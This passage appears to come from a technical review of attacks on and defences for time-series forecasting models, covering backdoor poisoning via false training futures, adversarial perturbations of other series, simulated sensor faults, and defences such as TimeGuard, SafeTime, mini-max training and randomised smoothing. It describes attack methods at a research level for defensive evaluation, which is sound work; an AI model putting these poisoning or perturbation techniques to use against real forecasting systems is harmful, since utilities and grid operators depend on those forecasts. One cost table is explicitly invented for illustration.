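|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 17.6 → 18.0 | 14.2 → 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 → 10.7 | 15.9 → 66.5 |
| ETTm1 (transformer data) | 1.11 → 1.27 | 0.81 → 1.44 |

On the traffic data, TimeGuard nearly tripled the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target and raised the clean error by only 2.5%. On ETTm1, the clean error rose by 14%. This is well above the 5% limit in the paper's abstract, which describes the traffic results. A large distance shows only that the forecast missed the attacker's target, not that the forecast is right.

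Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual on the traffic data, whereas ten-step adversarial training takes about eight times as long. TimeGuard adds no computation when forecasting. Nguyen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to pass both tests for the trusted pool, and TimeGuard still doubled the distance, from 15.3 to 30.6.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, look for the false futures instead of the trigger. They argue that, under squared error and with enough data, the best forecast is the average of the outcomes that follow a given past. If the false futures after the trigger average 20 MW above normal, the model learns to forecast 20 MW above normal. The attacker can vary the examples, but removing the shift they share would also remove the backdoor. Each example the attacker adds therefore strengthens the attack and also adds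 to the evidence of it.

SafeTime, a defence developed by Obioma and colleagues, searches for unusual patterns that recur more often than the time of day would explain. It then replaces the training targets of suspicious series with estimates from the other series recorded at the same time. Obioma and colleagues measure an attack's success as the share of forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth when the trigger is present, minus the same share without the trigger. SafeTime reduced this figure from 0.644 to 0.013 for the BackTime attack. Even when an attacker could test poisoned data against the complete defence, SafeTime identified 351 of the 352 altered series. No input-level defence of a forecaster has undergone a comparable adaptive test.

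SafeTime assumes that the attacker altered only a minority of the series and that these can be predicted from the rest. The second assumption holds for most neighbouring traffic sensors but not for 4 of the 21 weather series. A foundation model's training data contain thousands of largely unrelated series, so the method may not work for pretraining.

Both defences also require the defender to control the training. BadTime's victim outsources it, and a utility that downloads a foundation model is in a similar position, although Xiang and colleagues attacked only models trained on a single dataset. The remaining option is to fine-tune the finished model on trusted data. Fine-tuning on 5% of the original training data removed only 18 to 52% of BadTime's effect. Fine-tuning on half of the data removed 86 to 95%, but a victim who can do that much training has little reason to outsource it.

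Adversarial training on poisoned data would not prevent a backdoor, because it perturbs only the inputs and treats the recorded future as correct. If that future is false, the model learns to forecast it. Perturbing the trigger slightly during training might make the backdoor more reliable, since the model would learn to respond to imperfect copies of the trigger. Adversarial fine-tuning on trusted data could weaken a backdoor, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but there seems to be no test of this on a forecasting model.

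### Faults that change the structure of the data

Sensors and systems also fail without an attacker. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on four kinds of simulated fault:

- a brief shock that also arrives early, late or stretched in time
- a broken relationship between series, such as two that normally rise together but now move in opposite directions
- a change of regime, with a new trend or cycle and blocks of missing readings around the change
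- a faulty sensor whose error spreads to other parts of the system and causes further missing readings

Each model received 336 past steps and forecast the next 96. Zhao and colleagues placed each fault in a part of the window that mattered for the forecast, at five severity levels on six datasets. They forecast every window with and without the fault, and compared both forecasts with the original future values.

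The main measure is the mean squared error with faults divided by the error without them, calculated for each dataset and then averaged. A ratio of 1 means that faults made no difference.

| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
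| Repeat the last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |

The three foundation models have the highest ratios of all 21 models. Zhao and colleagues also call all three top-tier on clean data, but only TimesFM fits that description when the models are ranked by squared error. It came second, while Chronos came 11th and Moirai 13th.

The ratio of error with faults to clean error penalises accurate models, because a smaller clean error makes the ratio larger. On the electricity dataset, TimesFM's error with faults was only 25% higher than the error from repeating the last reading, but its ratio was 2,090, compared with 85. Nearly all of that difference comes from TimesFM's clean error, which was about a twentieth as large.

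Zhao and colleagues answer that the foundation models also had the largest absolute increases in error, between 152 and 165. This supports their ranking, but a forecast that just repeats the last reading had an increase of 128, so the foundation models' increases were only about 19 to 29% larger. By median percentage increase, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, Moirai ranked 10th for robustness, Chronos 17th and TimesFM 18th, while iTransformer came last.

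The same objection applies to the paper's finding that more accurate models are less robust (a correlation of −0.54). Robustness here is measured by the percentage increase in error, so dividing by the clean error probably explains part of the correlation. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their error with faults, clean accuracy was almost unrelated to the ranking under regime changes and spreading sensor faults (correlations of 0.03 and 0.06). Clean accuracy would therefore be little help to a utility choosing a model to cope with these two faults.

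In many cases, the type of fault affected forecast error much more than the type of model did. Shocks raised each model's median error by at most 18%, and broken relationships between series raised it by at most 3%. All 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold came from regime changes or spreading sensor faults. It is unsurprising that broken relationships had little effect on models that forecast each series separately, since those models never used the relationships.

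Zhao and colleagues suggest that foundation models fail because they rely on patterns learned in pretraining and cannot adapt when those patterns break. This may explain some of the damage, but a forecast that just repeats the last reading uses no learned patterns and also failed badly. A simpler explanation is that these models follow their input. In the regime test, the input shows a new trend, but forecasts are still scored against the future of the unaltered series. A forecaster that sensibly continues the new trend therefore scores worse than one that barely responds to its input. The LSTM's error hardly changed under faults, but the model ranked only 14th on clean data.

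The test is more realistic for broken sensors, because a sensor fault does not change the true future values. An operator can catch some of these faults with simple checks, such as an alarm when a meter reports exactly the same value for hours. ILID might miss a false regime change, because both parts of the window would show it. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences.

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget would not cover faults of this size, and a larger budget would train the model to disregard much of its input. Training on simulated faults is more direct, and Zhao and colleagues have published the code that generates theirs. The developer would need to pair sensor faults with future values unaffected by the fault, and real regime changes with the values that followed. Otherwise the model would learn to ignore both.

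## How cheap and heavy defences are compared

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of defence is *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022), which tested noise-based defences and a form of adversarial training on the same small forecasting models, with the same data and attacks. Its main model was DeepVAR, a version of the recurrent DeepAR model that forecasts several related series together. The study predates time-series foundation models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for them.

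### Attacking one series through others

DeepVAR forecast ten series at once in these tests, so each forecast depended on the history of all ten. An attacker can therefore distort one customer's forecast by altering only other customers' records, and a check of that customer's own meter would not reveal the attack.

The attacker may change each reading by at most half the largest value in the window, and may alter at most κ of the other series. The attacker tries to halve the forecast and then to double it, and the reported error is the larger of the two.

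With hundreds of series, an attacker can't try every combination of κ series. The simpler of the two attacks first runs PGD on all the series, including the target. It then discards the changes to the target, adds up the absolute changes to each of the other series, and keeps only the changes to the κ series with the largest totals. This solution is rough because PGD computes the changes as if the attacker would make all of them.

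The other attack uses a "sparse layer", which learns to generate random perturbations. For each series i, it draws a change from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread, and applies that change with probability

r_i = κ · √γ_i / ( √d · √(γ_1 + … + γ_d) )

Here d is the number of series and γ_i is a learned positive number, larger for series that are more useful to the attacker. The probabilities sum to at most κ, so the attacker alters at most κ series on average.

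A single draw can alter more than κ series. With ten series, κ = 5 and equal values of γ, each series has a 50% chance of selection, and about a quarter of draws alter more than five of the nine available series. The published algorithm also has a limit on the size of each change but no step that enforces it. Both problems could make the sparse layer look stronger than PGD at the same κ.

On electricity data, PGD raised the forecast error by 20% when it altered one other series and by 102% when it altered five. With five series, the sparse layer more than tripled the error. But the attacker needs a model that connects the series. Perturbations computed on a single-series DeepAR model raised DeepVAR's error only from 0.288 to 0.322, while perturbations computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390. The first TimesFM forecasts each series separately, so an indirect attack like this would have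 no effect on it.

### Training the forecaster and the attacker together

The heavier defence, which Liu, Park and colleagues call mini-max, trains a sparse layer alongside the forecaster. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and train the sparse layer to push forecasts further from the true values.
2. Hold the sparse layer fixed and train the forecaster to give the true values a high probability despite the perturbations.

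The defender doesn't know which series a real attacker will target or how many they will alter. The sparse layer may therefore perturb any series during training, and κ is always 5.

Training with the sparse layer takes less computation than adversarial training with PGD, because the layer produces a perturbation in one pass instead of running a new search for each window. If the two steps alternate batch by batch, training takes roughly 1.7 times as much computation as normal training, about the same as single-step adversarial training. Liu, Park and colleagues compare the defences on error but give no training times.

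The two lighter defences are data augmentation and randomised smoothing. Data augmentation trains the forecaster on readings with about 10% random noise. Randomised smoothing uses the same noise in training and also averages over noisy copies of the window when forecasting. Both therefore need retraining, although smoothing can also be applied to an existing model without it.

### Results on small forecasters

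The table shows results under the PGD attack on four datasets: road traffic in San Francisco, household and business electricity use, New York taxi rides and visits to Wikipedia pages. The error measure is weighted quantile loss, which scores nine quantiles of the forecast and divides by the true values. For a forecast with no spread, a loss of 0.3 would mean an average error of 30%.

| Dataset | Series altered | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
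|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| | 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| | 1 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.12 |
| | 9 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
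| | 1 | 0.243 | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| | 9 | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Which defence did better depended mostly on how many series the attacker altered. When the attacker altered one, at least one of the two lighter defences had a lower error than mini-max in five of eight tests (four datasets, each under two attacks). Mini-max beat both lighter defences in 23 of the 24 tests where the attacker altered five or more.

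Mini-max helped most clearly on the traffic data, where its error barely changed even with nine altered series. On the taxi data, the error roughly doubled under the largest attack with or without the defence, so mini-max led mainly because it forecast better on clean data. On the Wikipedia data, its clean error was nearly three times that of smoothing, a serious drawback unless attacks are common.

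These figures are also noisy. Outside the traffic tests, each figure covers only the final forecast step of a single series. On the electricity data with nine altered series, the published spread is about 0.4 around errors of 0.75 to 0.84, so the ranking there could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't state whether the attacks were recomputed for each defended model. On the Wikipedia data, the mini-max model's error fell from 0.233 to 0.168 under attack, so those perturbations evidently didn't exploit its weaknesses.

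### Where the cheaper defence did as well or better

The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. The lighter defences trained on changes of about 10%, while the attacker could change readings by half the window's maximum. With 30% noise on the electricity data, smoothing had slightly lower error than mini-max when the attacker altered seven series (0.645 against 0.651) or nine (0.734 against 0.750). But its error on clean data was 0.305, 42% higher than mini-max's and slightly higher than with no defence.

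Changing the error measure can also reverse the ranking. When the PGD attack altered nine electricity series, mini-max had the lowest quantile loss but the highest average percentage error, at 125%, compared with 101% for no defence and 91% for augmentation. The percentage error uses only the mean of the forecast distribution and gives extra weight to hours with low demand. An operator who buys power according to the mean forecast might prefer augmentation, while one who sets reserves from the quantiles might prefer mini-max. When the sparse-layer attack altered five or seven series, mini-max did best on both measures.

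Mini-max failed badly on Informer, a transformer that makes point forecasts. The next table gives its squared error on the traffic data with a 24-hour horizon.

| Series altered | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.255 | 0.457 |
| 9 | 1.314 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 2.182 |

Here mini-max, the heavier defence, did worse than no defence at every attack size, and smoothing did best. With a 168-hour horizon, smoothing did best until the attacker altered all nine series, at which point mini-max did slightly better. Informer is more similar to most foundation models than DeepVAR is, so DeepVAR's results are weak evidence about whether mini-max would help TimesFM or Moirai.

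### Later comparisons

For foundation models, the closest equivalents are two separate tests. Ma and colleagues tested their detector ILID, a light defence, and Zhang and colleagues' revised study tested adversarial fine-tuning, a heavy one. The two groups used different attacks, budgets and data.

*MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) combines a heavy defence with randomness. It makes copies of a small transformer forecaster, adds noise to one part of each copy's weights, and fine-tunes every copy on adversarial inputs. Each forecast is the average output of a random selection of the copies. Training took 6 to 91 times as long as it did for the original model.

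On appliance energy use, Bhardwaj and colleagues' ensembles cut the error under the largest BIM attack by 98%, from 3.865 to 0.079. The target values apparently ran from 0 to 1, so the undefended model's error was nearly four times the range, and a large percentage reduction is easy to get from an error that size. The researchers compared the ensembles only with an undefended model, so the results don't show whether a single adversarially fine-tuned model would have done as well with much less computation. They also trained a separate set of copies for each attack and tested it on that same attack, and they left adaptive attacks to future work.

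*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) directly compares the cost and robustness of an ensemble defence and adversarial training for time-series classifiers. The ensemble averages the outputs of six models, one trained normally and five trained with different random changes to the input, such as added noise, smoothing or missing segments. The adversarial training used 40 PGD steps. Han compared the two on a public archive of 128 datasets. The table gives accuracy for the InceptionTime classifier.

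| | No defence | Adversarial training | Six-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Under FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| Under BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Under PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Training time, relative | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Models run per prediction | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The ensemble did better than the adversarially trained classifier under five of the six attacks that Han tried, and took 29% as long to train. With a different classifier, it did better under all six. But each prediction requires running six models, and an ensemble usually improves accuracy even without a defence, so a fairer control would be an ensemble of six normally trained classifiers. All six attacks also used gradients, and Han attributes the result to the random changes disrupting those gradients.

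### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model resists gradient attacks only because its gradients are missing or misleading. Harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them another way.

TimeMoE is the most likely example among foundation models. On the Electricity dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured a RED (relative increase in error) of 0.19 under PGD but 0.37 under the black-box attack SimBA. On the Jena weather data, RED was 0.04 under PGD and 0.41 under SimBA.

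Results from targeted attacks support the same conclusion. PGD directly optimises for a forecast closer to the attacker's target, yet when the target was half or double TimeMoE's clean forecast, it moved the forecast slightly further away. SimBA closed 60% of the distance to the half target and 38% of the distance to the double target. Against TimesFM, PGD did better than SimBA on both targets.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that PGD is hindered by TimeMoE's gating mechanism, which sends each part of the input to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. If raising one reading by 3 MW switched it to another expert and moved the forecast by 20 MW, the gradient at the clean reading would still describe only the current expert, and might point towards lowering the reading instead. PGD would then move away from the switch. SimBA has a better chance of finding it because it tries actual changes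 in both directions.

Masking can reverse which model looks more robust. On Electricity, TimeMoE looks more robust than Moirai under PGD, with a RED of 0.19 against 0.31. Under SimBA, TimeMoE's RED is 0.37 and Moirai's is 0.06. If each model is scored by its worse result, Moirai is slightly more robust. Even these scores may be too low, because a stronger attack might damage either model more.

This problem tends to favour lighter defences that rely on rounding or randomness, because tests that use only ordinary gradient attacks can make them look better than they are. Nobody has published a test of whether Han's ensemble keeps its lead under attacks that average over its randomness or avoid gradients. Adversarially trained models can also have misleading gradients, especially after single-step training.

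### Budgets and scores that don't match

Results from separate studies are hard to compare partly because researchers measure the attacker's budget in different ways. The table applies five published budget rules to the same made-up electricity series. The series has a long-run average of 100 MW and a historical range of 50 to 150 MW. Its current window has a peak of 130 MW and a standard deviation of 15 MW.

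| Study | Rule | Largest change to a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues (attacks on TimeGPT) | 2% of the dataset's mean | 2 MW |
| *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* | 10% of the reading | 10 MW for a reading of 100 MW |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.5 after scaling to a range of 0 to 1 | 10 to 50 MW |
| Liu, Park and colleagues | Half the window's largest value | 65 MW |
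| Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 to 1 times the window's variance | 56 to 225 MW |

The largest of these changes is more than a hundred times the smallest. The studies also differ in how many readings or series the attacker may alter, so converting the sizes to megawatts would not make the budgets equal.

The scores vary just as much. RED is relative to the clean error, quantile loss covers the whole forecast distribution, and Krishan and colleagues report the percentage by which a defence reduces error under attack. That percentage tends to grow with the attack budget, because a larger attack makes the undefended model worse.

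Detectors need an extra step before anyone can compare them with trained models, because a missed-attack rate is not a forecast error. Let m be the share of attacks the detector misses and f the share of clean windows it wrongly flags. Let C be the model's clean error, A its error under attack and S the error of the forecast the operator substitutes after an alarm. The whole system then has

error under attack = (1 − m) · S + m · A

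clean error = (1 − f) · C + f · S

For TimesFM on the Northern Illinois data, Ma and colleagues' results give a miss rate m of 1%, a false-alarm rate f of 3.9%, a clean error C of 0.257 and an error under attack A of 0.665. If the substitute's error were 0.40, the system's error would be about 0.40 under attack and 0.26 on clean data. An adversarially fine-tuned TimesFM would have to beat those figures. The system's error under attack depends far more on the substitute than on the detector's 1% miss rate. The calculation assumes that missed attacks do typical damage.

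### A fair test

A useful comparison would apply each defence to the same weights from one open foundation model. It should test every defence on the same windows, taken from series that are absent from the model's pretraining data.

Researchers should set the attacker's budget as a multiple of each window's standard deviation and limit how many readings the attacker may change. They should test at least three budgets, including one larger than the developer used in training, and give their typical values in physical units. They should also set the strength of each defence, such as the amount of smoothing noise, on separate data.

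Researchers should recompute every attack on the complete defended system, including its filter, detector or random noise. Gradient attacks need the usual workarounds for rounding and randomness, and researchers should run black-box attacks as well. PGD alone isn't enough even against ordinary models. When *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* required changes to the input to stay consistent across overlapping windows, PGD raised the squared error of four small forecasters by an average of 3.1% on the electricity-transformer data, compared with 4.3% for a single gradient step and 6.5% for the paper's own attack. Researchers should score each window by the largest error that any attack caused.

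Every defence should produce a forecast, so a detector needs a substitute forecast for the windows it flags. The results should include the absolute error on clean and attacked inputs, as well as the error on the worst few per cent of windows. A simple baseline, such as repeating last week's values, would show whether a defended model is still worth using. An ensemble defence should also be compared with an undefended ensemble of the same size.

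Distinguishing a detector that misses 1% of attacks from one that misses 3% requires testing each on nearly 800 attacked windows. Ma and colleagues had about 103 per dataset for TimesFM.

**Cost.** The researchers should report the computation for training, including trial runs, and the computation and delay for each forecast.

Such a test would not take much compute. For the first TimesFM with 512-reading windows, 300 rounds of PGD take about 0.09 seconds per window on one of the cores used to train it. Attacking 1,000 windows from each of eight datasets at three budgets would take 36 minutes. If the defence runs 100 noisy copies and the attack uses all of them in every round, the test would take about 60 hours.

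### How the ranking can change

The figures in this table are invented to show how the best choice can depend on the attacker's budget and on how many forecasts the system makes. Compute is in GPU-hours and includes both the defence's training and the forecasting.

| Defence | Clean error | Error, small budget | Error, large budget | Compute, 1 million forecasts | Compute, 100 million forecasts |
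|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Filter | 11 | 14 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Smoothing, 100 copies | 11 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 12 | 16 | 20 | 100 | 110 |

The filter has the lowest error against small attacks, and fine-tuning has the lowest against large ones. Smoothing needs a tenth as much compute as fine-tuning for a million forecasts, but nine times as much for 100 million. The two need the same compute at about 10 million forecasts, which a utility with 1,000 hourly series would make in 14 months and one with a million meters in about ten hours.

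Real results show similar reversals. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on models that predict vehicles' paths. One version adds noise to the vehicle's acceleration and steering and averages 20 predictions. For one model on driving-simulator data, it cut the average error from 0.84 to 0.76 metres when the attacker could shift the path by up to half a metre, but raised it from 2.06 to 2.56 metres when the limit was one metre. Testing at only one limit would have given the wrong answer for the other. The study did not compare smoothing with adversarial training.

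The time a defence takes can also depend on the number of models being trained. Obioma and colleagues compared two defences against poisoned training data: SafeTime, which cleans a dataset once, and TimeGuard, which adds to every model's training time. For one model, SafeTime took between a quarter of TimeGuard's time and about the same time. For six models, it took between a twenty-fourth and a sixth of TimeGuard's time. The difference in cost is probably larger than the difference in time, since SafeTime ran on a single CPU core and TimeGuard on a GPU.

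The frequency of attacks also matters. In the invented table, fine-tuning adds 2 to the clean error and removes 30 from the error under large attacks, so it lowers the average error only if more than about 6% of windows are attacked. An operator might still choose it when attacks are much rarer, because one very bad forecast can cause a blackout, while many slightly worse ones only make power a little more expensive.
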